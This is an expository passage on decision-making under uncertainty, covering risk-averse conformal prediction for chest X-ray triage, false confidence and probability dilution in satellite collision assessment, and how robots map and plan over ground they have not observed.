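The utility table explains much of this. Maximin recommends tests for any set of two or more conditions, so the cautious policy chooses no action only when it can exclude everything except normal. The expected-utility policy can send home a patient who has a substantial chance of COVID-19, because missing a case is only 10 points worse than the best act in the table. If this seems reckless, the table may understate the harm of missing a case. Kiyani and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the table and its clinical justification, and presented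 it as a proof of concept. They expected other reasonable tables to give similar results.

Risk-Averse Calibration was also tested on film recommendations, using the MovieLens dataset, in which users rate films from 1 to 5. Recommending a film earned a utility equal to the user's rating minus 3, and not recommending it earned 0. At a 5% risk level, the method recommended 75% fewer of the films users had rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility policy did, but its average utility was 15% lower. A bad film does little harm, so most users would probably prefer the higher average.

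### Safe on average, but not for every act

In the example with two kinds of patient, Risk-Averse Calibration has 95% coverage overall, but this average doesn't show the risk of taking no action, the only choice that can do serious harm. The set contains the true condition of every patient who gets tests, so all the misses are among the patients sent home, 10% of whom are ill.

Hullman and colleagues note that some medical papers mistakenly describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The stated coverage is an average over new cases and over possible collections of past ones. No method can guarantee this coverage for every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. A method can guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as patients of a certain age, but it needs more data.

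Patients who receive the same act also form a group, but nobody can define it in advance because the act depends on the prediction set. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each act its own weight on coverage and adjusting all the weights together. The method guarantees that whichever act the agent takes, the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. In the example, this would rule out sending the first kind of patient home at the 5% level.

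They repeated the X-ray experiment at that level. Their method was the only one with enough coverage for every act, and it made fewer serious mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration, though its guarantees were slightly lower on average. It also recommended quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never recommended it. Under the utility table, maximin recommends quarantine only if the set is {COVID-19}, so the other methods apparently never produced that set.

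The sets in this experiment were large. Risk-Averse Calibration's sets included an average of 3.25 of the four conditions, and the new method's included 3.37, so the average set excluded less than one condition. Much of the safety came from sending patients for tests. This is sensible if testing is cheap, but an agent without a similar option would gain much less from such sets.

The sufficiency theorem also becomes weaker with a guarantee for each act. A prediction set still leads to a safe policy, but perhaps not the best one. Zhu and colleagues describe a specialized act that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. An agent free to choose any policy could use it on exactly those cases, but one working from sets may have to use a default act for some of them, because changing the sets also changes which cases receive the specialized act.

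### When new cases differ from old ones

Coverage can fail if new cases differ from those used for calibration. Suppose a hospital calibrates its sets during a month with few COVID-19 cases, and then a wave begins. Patients whose X-rays look nearly normal are now more likely to be infected, so sets that leave out COVID-19 will be wrong more often than the hospital expects, and the hospital won't be able to tell this from the sets alone.

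Hullman and colleagues describe two responses. If the hospital knows how its patients have changed, it can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Otherwise it can keep adjusting the threshold, making the sets larger after a run of misses. The second response works only if the hospital finds out about its misses and can tolerate them. It suits a doctor who gets laboratory results a day later better than a walker testing snow bridges, who may not survive the first miss.

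The agent's own actions can also make past cases misleading. A patient's condition at the time of an X-ray doesn't depend on what the doctor does next, but their recovery does. Medical records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records will make it look worse than it is.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) adapts risk-averse conformal prediction to this problem. Its algorithm calibrates only on past cases in which the recorded act matches the one the new policy would choose. It then weights each case by 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient would receive that act. A patient who got the drug but had only a 10% chance of getting it counts ten times, to represent the nine similar patients who probably got something else as well. The method needs good estimates of these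 probabilities. It also doesn't work for an act nobody has tried, since there are no past cases to weight.

### How bad are the outcomes left out?

Value at risk limits how often an agent falls short of its guarantee, but not how far short it falls. Suppose sending home a patient with COVID-19 were ten times as bad as in the table. The patient is normal with probability 0.90, so at the 15% level the value at risk of no action would still be 10, and the doctor would still send the patient home.

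Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, tested such a case. They converted the utilities into losses by subtracting them from 10, then multiplied the losses from serious mistakes with sick patients by ten, so that missing a case of COVID-19 carried a loss of 100 instead of 10. As the risk level rose, the average loss under Risk-Averse Calibration grew sharply. The expected-utility policy did well on average loss, as expected when the losses reflect how bad the mistakes are. Under the new losses, such a policy would order tests even for the patient above, because taking no action has an expected loss of 9.9 and testing has one of 5.6.

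Simeone recommends conditional value at risk for agents that care about the severity of failures. This is the average utility over the worst share α of the probability. For no action at the 15% level, the worst 15% consists of the 10% chance that the patient is ill and another 5% taken from the chance that the patient is normal. The average is

(0.06 × 0 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.15 = 3.4.

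For tests, the worst 15% all comes from the chance that the patient is normal, so the average is 4.

| Measure at α = 15% | No action | Further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, original table | 10 | 4 |
| Value at risk, serious losses × 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Conditional value at risk, original table | 3.4 | 4 |
| Conditional value at risk, serious losses × 10 | −56 | 4 |

An agent using conditional value at risk orders tests in both cases, and would have a much stronger reason to do so if the losses were larger. The measure is also a version of the worst-case rule for credal sets, because it equals the lowest expected utility over all distributions that give no state more than 1/α times its original probability. At the 15% level (α = 0.15), these distributions can raise the chance of COVID-19 from 6% to up to 40%.

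The drawback is that the agent again needs probabilities for the rare outcomes, which are usually the hardest to estimate. A prediction set alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the outcomes it excludes.

Wang and Dobriban offer a compromise that needs only the set, the risk level and the losses. Suppose an act's worst loss is L_in inside the set and L_out outside it. If the set has coverage of at least 1 − α, the act's expected loss can't be higher than

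L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0).

The agent chooses the act for which this limit is lowest. With the set {normal} and α = 15%, the limit for no action is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 under the original losses and 0.15 × 100 = 15 under the larger ones. The limit for tests is 6 in both cases, because the worst loss from testing occurs when the patient is normal. The doctor sends the patient home under the original losses and orders tests under the larger ones.

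Wang and Dobriban's method also adapts the sets to this rule. In their X-ray experiment with the larger losses, it almost eliminated the worst mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of the expected-utility policy. The rule assigns all the excluded probability to the worst outcome outside the set. This can make an agent too cautious, since a one-in-a-million disaster outside the set counts as much as one with a probability of α.

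## Can a probability make a dangerous situation look safe?

Conformal prediction uses past cases to correct a model's errors. Satellite operators have few past collisions to learn from, so they calculate the chance of each possible collision from tracking data. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that this probability can make a satellite look safe merely because the operator doesn't know where it is.

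A conjunction is a close approach between two objects in orbit. Radar and other sensors measure both orbits with some error, and a satellite's operator uses these measurements to predict how close the objects will come. If a collision seems likely enough, the operator can fire the satellite's thrusters to change its path. A collision would scatter debris that threatens other satellites, but every maneuver interrupts the mission and carries some risk.

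### How worse data lower the probability

The standard calculation uses three lengths. R is the combined radius of the two objects, which collide if their centers pass within R of each other. D is the estimated distance between the centers at closest approach. S is the standard deviation of the error in the estimated position, which we can take to be the same in every direction. The calculation spreads a bell-shaped probability distribution around the estimated position and adds up the part that falls inside a circle of radius R. If the estimate is a direct hit, so that D = 0, then

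P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

The highest collision probability the operator can calculate is 39% when the error S equals R, about 0.5% when S is 10R, and about 0.005% when S is 100R. So when S is 10R, the operator is always at least 99.5% confident that the objects will miss each other, even if they are going to collide.

Balch and colleagues also worked through an estimated near miss, with D = 5R.

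| Position error S | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.21% |
| 3.5R | 1.5% |
| 20R | 0.12% |
| 160R | 0.002% |

With precise data, the collision probability is low because the operator has good evidence of a miss. As the error grows, more of the distribution reaches the collision circle and the probability rises. If the error keeps growing, the distribution eventually becomes so spread out that little of it falls inside any small circle, and the probability drops again, an effect called probability dilution.

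Diluted probabilities are common because a satellite is a few meters across, while errors in its predicted position are usually hundreds of meters, or kilometers for predictions more than a week ahead. Balch and colleagues therefore describe errors above 10R as usual.

The same formula would make sense if the spread came from aleatory uncertainty. Suppose two satellites are certainly on a collision course, and one is tumbling and has a thruster that its operator can barely control. A strong push in a random direction will probably prevent the collision, and a stronger push is more likely to. The push makes the satellites safer because it changes the path of one of them, which random errors in the data don't do.

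### Thresholds that a collision cannot reach

Satellite operators usually maneuver when the probability of collision passes a threshold. This is typically 1 in 10,000 (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*). The European Space Agency (ESA) generally uses the same threshold in low orbits, though it may consider 1 in 100,000 to allow more time for planning (Sánchez, Vasile and colleagues, 2024, *Treatment of epistemic uncertainty in conjunction analysis with Dempster-Shafer theory*). According to Balch and colleagues, NASA's conjunction group ignores events with a probability below 1 in 10 million and treats those above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk.

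The computed probability of even a direct hit falls below 1 in 10,000 once S exceeds about 71R, and below the 4.4 in 10,000 threshold once S exceeds about 34R. If the combined radius is five meters, an operator using that threshold can't detect any collision until the position error falls below about 170 meters.

Detection becomes unreliable well before these limits. When S is much larger than R, the computed probability is approximately

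(R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

If the satellites are heading for a direct hit, D varies only because of noise, and the second factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With a threshold of t, an operator therefore misses a fraction of direct hits equal to about 2tS²/R², up to a maximum of 1.

| Position error S | Direct hits missed, threshold 1 in 10,000 | Direct hits missed, threshold 4.4 in 10,000 |
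|---|---|---|
| 10R | 2% | 9% |
| 20R | 8% | 35% |
| 50R | 50% | 100% |
| 100R | 100% | 100% |

Balch and colleagues simulated the tracking errors and found the same detection rates for the higher threshold, 91.2% at 10R and 64.8% at 20R. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, but no single threshold gives the same rate for every conjunction, so the operator would have to set a new one for each combination of errors.

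### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. An operator with poor data has little reason to believe that two satellites will collide, and so assigns a low probability to a collision. Under the rule, the probability of a miss must then be high, even though the operator has little evidence for a miss either.

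A method shows false confidence when it has a high probability of assigning high belief to a false proposition. The false confidence theorem applies to methods that turn data into a probability distribution over a continuous quantity, such as a position. The distribution's density must have a finite peak for almost every possible set of data, as it does in practice with most Bayesian methods for such quantities. For any true value of the quantity, any confidence level below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is a false proposition to which the method will assign at least that confidence, at least that often.

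The proof constructs one. Let the confidence be 1 − α and the frequency p.

1. Find a height η that the peak of the density stays below with probability at least p.
2. Draw a region around the true value with a size of α/η.
3. Whenever the peak is below η, the region's probability is at most its size times η, which is α.
4. The proposition that the true value lies outside the region is false, but it then has a probability of at least 1 − α.

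For example, suppose a rod is exactly 100 cm long, and a ruler measures it with a standard error of 1 cm. If the agent starts with a flat prior, which treats all lengths as equally likely, its probability density after the measurement is at most 0.4 per centimeter. The claim that the length differs from 100 cm by more than 0.6 mm is false. Yet the agent gives it a probability of at least 95% whatever the measurement, because the 1.2 mm interval that the claim excludes can hold at most 5% of the probability.

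Only someone who already knew the answer would ask about that interval. The theorem therefore seems harmless, and *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) reports that most statisticians have dismissed it, apparently because they doubt that it affects any hypothesis of interest. Some ordinary claims are unaffected. In the ruler example, if the rod is 100 cm or longer, there is at most a 5% chance that the agent will be 95% confident that it is shorter.

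Satellite operators, however, have to ask about a collision, which corresponds to a small circle in a wide area of possible positions, much like the narrow interval around 100 cm.

False confidence can also affect claims that are not about small regions. The statistician Charles Stein described a case in which someone measures many quantities to estimate their combined length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose there are 100 quantities, each measured with a standard error of 1, and the true sum of squares is 100. The errors raise the measured sum to about 200. A Bayesian with a flat prior on each quantity then adds another 100 for uncertainty and gets a distribution centered near 300. In almost every repetition, this Bayesian will be more than 99% confident that the true sum is above 150.

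The theorem proves that affected propositions exist, but doesn't identify them. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) treats this as the main danger, because an agent that doesn't know which of its probabilities to distrust can't correct for them. To find out whether a probability is affected, the agent has to simulate how its method would perform on the question it cares about, as Balch and colleagues did for collisions.

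### Limiting belief in false propositions

The statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a standard that rules out severe false confidence. Under their validity criterion, for every false proposition A and every α between 0 and 1,

P(the data lead to a belief in A of at least 1 − α) ≤ α.

A method that meets this standard will be 95% confident of any particular false proposition at most 5% of the time. The false confidence theorem shows that no method that produces a probability distribution of the kind described above can meet the standard for every proposition. A belief function can meet it, because it may give low belief to both a collision and a miss. But not every belief function meets it, since an almost additive one would have almost the same problem.

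Confidence regions pass the test. A 95% confidence region is a set of possible values produced by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. Suppose the agent gives a belief of 0.95 to every proposition that is true throughout the region, and 0 to every other proposition. The agent can then be 95% confident of a false proposition only if the region misses the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time.

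This uses only one level of confidence. Martin and Liu's theory of inferential models covers methods that turn data into degrees of belief, and includes finer measures that also meet the criterion. One version uses a possibility measure. It rates each possible position by the probability, if that position were the true one, of an estimate at least as far from it as the one observed. The plausibility of a collision is then the rating of the most possible position inside the collision circle. With equal errors in every direction and D greater than R, this is

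exp(−(D − R)²/2S²).

Applied to the estimated near miss at D = 5R, it gives very different results from the collision probability.

| Position error S | Probability of collision | Plausibility of collision | Belief in a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.21% | 4% | 96% |
| 3.5R | 1.5% | 52% | 48% |
| 20R | 0.12% | 98% | 2% |
| 160R | 0.002% | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The belief in a collision is 0 in every row because the best estimate is a miss. In the last row, the belief in a miss is also almost 0. An operator who looks only at probabilities would judge the last row safer than the first, while one who looks at belief in a miss would be reassured only by the first.

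### Maneuvering when ellipsoids overlap

Balch and colleagues recommend a simpler version for satellites. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. If the ellipsoids overlap or come within R of each other, a collision is plausible and the operator should consider a maneuver.

This limits how many collisions an operator misses. If two satellites collide while their ellipsoids are far enough apart, at least one satellite must be outside its ellipsoid. If each ellipsoid fails to contain its satellite with probability α, the chance of this is at most 2α, even if the two tracking errors are correlated. For ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations, α is about 0.11%, so an operator who maneuvers at every overlap will miss at most 0.227% of collisions, regardless of how precise the tracking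 is.

The calculation depends on the operator knowing how precise the tracking is. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve of known width and that the predictions aren't biased. Balch and colleagues warn that these assumptions may fail if the prediction is made too far in advance or from too little data.

An overlap also doesn't require an immediate maneuver. If the conjunction is still several days away, Balch and colleagues recommend collecting more tracking data, which usually shrinks the ellipsoids and may separate them.

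### Missed collisions and mistaken reassurances

Collisions are rare, so a Bayesian may accept a low collision probability when the data are poor. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not parked side by side. That conclusion is reasonable, although nothing in the data shows that they are far apart.

Suppose operators face a million conjunctions, each with an estimated direct hit and a position error of 100R. If the computed probability of 0.005% is accurate, 50 will end in a collision. Operators who declare every conjunction safe are wrong only 50 times, but they miss every collision. The Bayesian calculation controls the share of safe declarations that are wrong, but not the share of collisions that operators miss, which the validity criterion controls.

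Which of these matters more depends on what the operators can do. Maneuvering every time would prevent the 50 collisions but take a million maneuvers, or 20,000 per collision. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that preventing a collision justifies at most 10,000 maneuvers, so by that standard the operators are right not to maneuver.

They are also right to look again. If better tracking reduces the error to 10R before they have to decide, then with the same threshold they would maneuver in about 39,000 of the million conjunctions and prevent 49 of the 50 collisions. A Bayesian would see this benefit only by calculating the value of further tracking as well as the current probability. Under that calculation, as under the ellipsoid rule, poor data are a reason to get better data.

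The calculation works only if 0.005% of such conjunctions end in collisions. Balch and colleagues accept that a Bayesian method could control the number of collisions if its prior reflected how crowded the orbits are. They think operators could estimate an overall collision rate, but doubt that anyone could turn it into a prior for the positions of two particular satellites. This may be too pessimistic, because nobody steers debris toward a satellite, so the true positions are plausibly spread fairly evenly over a few hundred meters, as the standard calculation assumes. That assumption would be implausible for two spacecraft trying to dock.

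### Is the flat prior to blame?

The standard calculation effectively starts with a flat prior over positions, which strongly favors large distances because there is more area further out. If the collision circle around a satellite has radius R, the circle of radius 10R has 100 times the area, so it gets 100 times as much probability before any tracking.

*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) compares the flat prior with a reference prior, which in this problem treats all distances as equally likely. In the example, the estimated distance of 1 is less than the combined radius of 2, so the best estimate is a collision.

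| Method | Collision, error of 1 | Collision, error of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 73% | 0.0% |
| Reference prior | 89% | 1.6% |
| Confidence distribution | 92% | 100% |

The reference prior gives much higher probabilities than the flat prior when the data are poor, but they still fall toward zero as the error grows. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) argues that no default prior avoids the false confidence theorem, though false confidence does not arise if the prior probabilities are real features of the situation.

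A prior could also reserve a fixed probability for a collision. If an operator thinks 1 in 50,000 conjunctions of some type ends in a collision, uninformative data should leave that figure unchanged, so the probability wouldn't fall to zero as the error grew. It would still be below the usual threshold, so the operator would fail to prevent any collision for which the data were that poor. The flat prior explains why the probability keeps falling, but a realistic prior can also give high confidence in a false proposition when collisions are rare.

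For the confidence distribution in the last row of the table, the confidence in a collision is instead the probability that the estimated distance would be at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly R. If a collision is coming, this confidence will be 5% or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the error. The method therefore meets the validity criterion for the claim that the satellites will miss each other, even though its confidences in a collision and a miss add up to 1.

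This weakens Balch and colleagues' case for giving up additivity. The false confidence theorem doesn't apply here, because the confidence distribution can put a lump of confidence on a distance of exactly zero, and so has no finite density there. The lump is odd if we read it as a probability, since with an error of 1 and an estimated distance of 0.2, the method assigns 98% confidence to the two centers coinciding exactly. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability* treats the lump as confidence, not probability, and defends it as a way to record how uncertain the data are.

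The simulations in the paper support its claim about coverage. Over 10,000 repetitions, only the confidence distribution produced intervals that, for every distance, contained the true distance as often as stated. The flat prior failed badly at some distances, and the reference prior less badly.

The paper's criticism of belief functions is less convincing. It shows that an operator who dismisses a collision whenever belief in it is close to zero would miss a glancing collision at least half the time. But Balch and colleagues' operator acts when a collision is plausible, even if belief in it is zero.

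Other researchers have inferred the miss distance directly instead of estimating the probability of a collision. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, showed that the usual probability estimate can be badly biased, but that the miss distance can be inferred very accurately. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) tests the hypothesis of a collision on a large NASA dataset and shows mathematically that the usual probability is systematically lower than the test's p-value.

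All these methods can limit missed collisions without being informative. With useless data, the value the confidence distribution assigns to a collision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, whether or not the satellites are on a collision course. An operator who maneuvers whenever it exceeds 5% will maneuver 95% of the time and miss 5% of collisions, which is no better than ignoring the data and maneuvering at random 95% of the time.

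### The cost of needless maneuvers

Hejduk and colleagues, who worked with NASA's conjunction program, measured how many extra maneuvers the cautious methods would require. They examined about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018 involving twelve NASA spacecraft and focused on those with diluted probabilities. They compared the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 with two alternatives.

One alternative, by the engineer Salvatore Alfano, shrinks the assumed position error until the probability peaks, then compares this maximum with the threshold. In one of the NASA cases, the ordinary probability was 6.9 in 10 million but the maximum was 4.6 in 10,000, so better data might have shown the conjunction to be dangerous. The method assumes that further tracking would not change the estimated distance, but it usually does.

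The other alternative, a version of the overlap rule, requires a maneuver if a 95% confidence ellipse for one object's position relative to the other touches the collision circle.

| Time before closest approach | Usual probability | Maximum probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Operators typically commit to a maneuver about two days ahead. At that point the overlap rule would have required an average of 30 maneuvers per spacecraft, compared with 4 under the usual rule. Changing the confidence level to 90% or 99% made little difference.

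Hejduk and colleagues agree that a diluted low probability doesn't show that a satellite is safe. Their table of possible verdicts lists this case as "No Conclusion". They still recommend doing nothing, because they think an operator should have evidence of danger before moving a satellite. Maneuvers can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks, and they interrupt scientific data collection. Their disagreement with Balch and colleagues is therefore about what to do by default when it's unknown whether the satellite is safe, as it was for the unproven squares in the cave.

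They also point out that operators already live with risks they can't see. At the time, there were about 500,000 pieces of debris at least 1 cm across, large enough to end most missions, but only about 22,000 objects were in the catalog, so operators could do nothing about roughly 95% of potential collisions. Hejduk and colleagues think it is inconsistent to accept those risks and then insist on a maneuver for every ambiguous warning. They expected the problem to grow, because a new radar, the Space Fence, would add many small objects with poorly known orbits to the catalog.

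Balch and colleagues reject this as an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". They have a point, since operators shouldn't ignore a risk they can reduce just because there is another they can't. If one maneuver in 20,000 prevents a collision, that benefit doesn't depend on how much invisible debris there is. But this doesn't answer the objection about the burden of maneuvering, and Balch and colleagues concede that current tracking may not allow an acceptable balance between collisions and maneuvers. They also disclose a commercial interest, as Balch's company has developed a collision-risk algorithm that it keeps private.

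Hejduk later co-wrote *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025), which describes the usual probability as a source of false confidence and proposes an alternative. The paper asks how likely it is that the best available data would make a dangerous conjunction look safe, and answers with significance tests or confidence intervals for the miss distance.

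### Separating uncertain cases from safe ones

Sánchez and colleagues use belief functions to give operators a third verdict. Before a conjunction, operators receive a series of messages with updated predictions. If the predictions disagree, the latest one may be unreliable even if its stated position error is small. The method uses the differences between messages to find a range for each part of the prediction, then computes the belief and plausibility that the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000.

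If even the plausibility is very low, no maneuver is necessary. If the plausibility is high enough and close to the belief, the operator should maneuver when the conjunction is near. If the gap between the two is large, the case is uncertain. The operator should then get more measurements if there is time and, if there isn't, examine the evidence more closely or maneuver as a precaution.

The method agreed with ESA's decisions in one high-risk and one low-risk conjunction. In another, ESA took no action because the latest collision probabilities were low, but the method classified the case as uncertain because earlier messages had been more worrying. It also classified a case as uncertain when the French space agency, CNES, had maneuvered. CNES had already allowed for the possibility that the reported position errors were wrong by rescaling them, within limits, to find the highest probability.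 About a day before closest approach, one message gave a probability below 1 in 100,000, while the rescaled figure was above 1 in 1,000. The last three messages agreed better with the rescaled figure.

The researchers then tested the method on 36,072 conjunctions of ESA's Swarm-A satellite between 2015 and 2022. ESA had selected 20 of these for closer study and maneuvered twice. The method's classifications after the final message depended heavily on how large the gap between belief and plausibility had to be for a case to count as uncertain.

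| Tolerated gap, as a share of the maximum | Maneuver | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 293 |
| 50% | 141 | 154 |
| 80% | 220 | 75 |

At the 10% setting, the method recommended as many maneuvers as ESA made, but left operators with almost 15 times as many cases to study. Sánchez and colleagues note that treating the parts of each prediction as independent makes the method too cautious. The database doesn't record true outcomes, so the test can't show whether any of the extra warnings were justified.

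The method doesn't remove probability dilution either, because it assesses the collision probability rather than the collision itself. If every message reports a position error of about 100R, every computed probability will be below 1 in 10,000. The messages are then consistent with each other, and the method classifies the conjunction as needing no maneuver.

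## How should a robot treat ground it has not observed?

A robot on the ground can often drive closer and look, whereas a satellite operator with poor data can only wait for better tracking. To approach safely, the robot needs a map that distinguishes ground it has seen from ground it hasn't, and a rule for how far it may go beyond what it has seen.

### What one number per cell leaves out

Many mobile robots use an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small square cells and stores the probability that each one is blocked. *Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013) describes the method, which Elfes developed in the 1980s for robots with sonar. Every cell starts at 1/2. If a perfect range sensor measures three meters, the cells along the beam before that point drop to 0, the cell at three meters rises to 1, and the cells behind it stay at 1/2 because the beam never reached them.

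Real sensors make errors, so the robot combines many readings. It usually stores the log-odds of each cell, L = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is blocked, because it can then update by Bayes's rule with a single addition. L is 0 when p is 1/2, positive when the cell is probably blocked, and negative when it is probably free. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, add 2 to a cell's log-odds when a laser beam ends in it and subtract 0.5 when a beam passes through. One hit therefore raises the probability that an unseen cell is blocked from 50% to 88%, and one pass lowers it from 50% to 38%.

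A cell with one hit and four passes has log-odds of 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so its probability of being occupied is 1/2, the same as for a cell behind a wall that no beam has reached. Elfes's rule for labeling cells would mark both "unknown". But the robot should treat them differently. The first cell's readings conflict, perhaps because someone walked through it or because a chair leg fills only part of it, and a few more readings of the same kind may not help. A single reading might be enough for the second cell.

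A simple remedy is to store a count of each cell's readings beside its log-odds. Berlenko and Krinkin tested a version of the grid that does this. The probabilities don't change, but the count would be five for the first cell and zero for the second.

The grid also leaves out how cells are related. A map of m × m cells has 2 to the power m² possible arrangements, far too many to track, so Elfes treats the cells as independent. In the cave, a grid would store pit probabilities of 0.31, 0.86 and 0.31 for the three squares. An agent that treated these as independent would calculate a 7% chance that all three squares are clear, although the breezes show that at least one has a pit. Elfes considers the simplification adequate for the robotic tasks he describes, but notes that recovering precise shapes may require a model that links neighboring cells.

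### Storing "unknown" separately

An evidential grid gives each cell a belief function that divides a mass of 1 among "free", "blocked" and "unknown", where "unknown" means the set containing both possibilities. A cell the robot has never observed has all its mass on "unknown".

Suppose one reading of a cell puts 0.6 on free and 0.4 on unknown, and a second puts 0.6 on blocked and 0.4 on unknown. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses in pairs:

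| | Second reading: blocked, 0.6 | Second reading: unknown, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reading: free, 0.6 | Conflict, 0.36 | Free, 0.24 |
| First reading: unknown, 0.4 | Blocked, 0.24 | Unknown, 0.16 |

The rule discards the conflict of 0.36 and divides the remaining masses by 0.64. The cell then has 0.375 on free, 0.375 on blocked and 0.25 on unknown, while an unobserved cell still has 0, 0 and 1. If the robot converts these to single probabilities by splitting the unknown mass equally, both cells get a probability of 1/2 of being blocked. The difference between the cells is therefore useful only to a planner that uses all three masses.

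Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020), in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, write that conflict between readings can reveal a moving object and that the unknown mass shows how thoroughly the robot has explored an area. Berlenko and Krinkin proved that every informative reading lowers the unknown mass, whatever the reading shows, so a planner can't take a low value to mean that the readings agree. If the contested cell above gets a second pair of readings like the first, its unknown mass falls from 0.25 to 0.09, although the robot is no closer to finding out whether the cell is blocked.

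### Does the richer map help a robot navigate?

Earlier studies had reported advantages for evidential grids, but Berlenko and Krinkin suspected that the comparisons were unfair. Researchers had usually chosen the strength of a reading separately for each kind of map, so one map might respond more strongly to the same laser beam. In Berlenko and Krinkin's first experiment, with three simulated robots, the evidential map showed the edges of obstacles 12% more sharply than the probabilistic map. They then set the belief masses so that a single reading would give the same probability in both maps, and repeated the experiment. This time the evidential map's edges were 22% less sharp.

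Even with matched settings, log-odds and Dempster's rule can give different probabilities when readings conflict. For a cell with one hit and four passes, the probability of occupancy is 0.50 under log-odds but 0.59 under Dempster's rule with the unknown mass split equally between occupied and free. Cells with conflicting readings are common at the edges of obstacles, where most of the mapping errors occur.

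Berlenko and Krinkin compared the maps in 15 simulated runs per condition and on laser scans from two real buildings. The table shows the share of tested cells that each map classified correctly.

| Setting | Log-odds | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Three simulated robots | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Intel Research Lab | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Freiburg Building 079 | 96.0% | 95.1% |

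They also had a route planner look for paths between 500 random pairs of points on maps of a simulated environment. It found one for 99.8% of the pairs with either map, and 76% of the routes were identical. The other routes rarely differed by much.

These results favor the simpler map for ground the robot has observed. They provide little evidence about unobserved ground, because the accuracy tests included only cells with at least three test readings, about 13–14% of the grid in the two real buildings. This left out the frontier between seen and unseen areas, where the unknown mass is largest. The maps also had to supply a single probability for each cell, so the experiment didn't test a planner that uses the unknown mass directly. Berlenko and Krinkin acknowledge both limits. The small advantage of log-odds also depends on how one matches the readings. Under another matching rule, the evidential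 map had slightly sharper edges, and the paper is inconsistent about which map then had the more accurate probabilities.

### Free, blocked or costly

Whichever map a robot uses, its planner needs a default for unobserved cells. Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses 10 cells of a room the robot has never observed, and a detour crosses 40 cells known to be clear.

A planner that treats unknown cells as free takes the direct route, which saves 30 cells if the room is passable. If there is a wall at the far end, the robot may drive nine cells in before seeing it, then drive back and take the detour, for a total of 58 cells. Entering is shorter on average if the room has more than a 37.5% chance of being passable. This comparison assumes that the robot sees any obstacle in time. A laser that scans horizontally will detect a wall, but it can miss descending stairs, and the robot will then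 fall.

A robot that treats unknown cells as blocked always takes the detour. It never falls down unseen stairs, but it travels 30 cells farther than necessary whenever the room is passable. In a building it has just entered, almost everything is unobserved, so there may be no known route to the goal. It therefore needs a separate rule for exploring, such as driving to the edge of the known area and looking.

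Elfes's planner treats unknown cells as costly. It picks the route with the lowest total cost, which combines the length of the route with a penalty for each cell that rises with its probability of being blocked. In a simple version, the cost is

length + w × (sum of the cells' probabilities).

The direct route then costs 10 + 5w, because each unseen cell has a probability of 1/2, and the detour costs 40. The robot enters the room if w is below 6, so the designer's choice of w determines the route. The penalty is the same for ten cells the robot has never seen as for ten cells with conflicting readings.

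The value of 1/2 is also a poor guide to whether the room is passable, because the ten cells aren't independent. A room is mostly open floor, so its cells tend to be clear together. A robot that kept records of earlier rooms could estimate how often they were passable and use that figure instead.

A robot can plan a route as if unseen cells were free, but drive slowly enough to stop within the ground it has already seen. If it can brake at 1 meter per second squared and sees two meters of clear floor ahead, it can drive at up to 2 meters per second. At a blind corner with half a meter in view, it has to slow to 1 meter per second. If the unseen ground turns out to be blocked, the robot may have to take a detour, but it can stop before it crashes, provided that its sensors can detect the hazard and nothing moves into its path.

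### Robots that freeze

People move into a robot's path, so the robot has to predict where they will be, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose three people walk side by side toward a robot half a meter wide, with their centers two meters apart. The robot keeps out of a circle around each person. Each circle's radius is 0.3 meters now and grows by 0.4 meters for every second of prediction. The gap between neighboring circles is 1.4 meters now, shrinks to 0.6 meters after one second, and closes before two seconds. If the robot will meet the people in two seconds, it finds no way through, even though it would fit easily if they kept walking straight.

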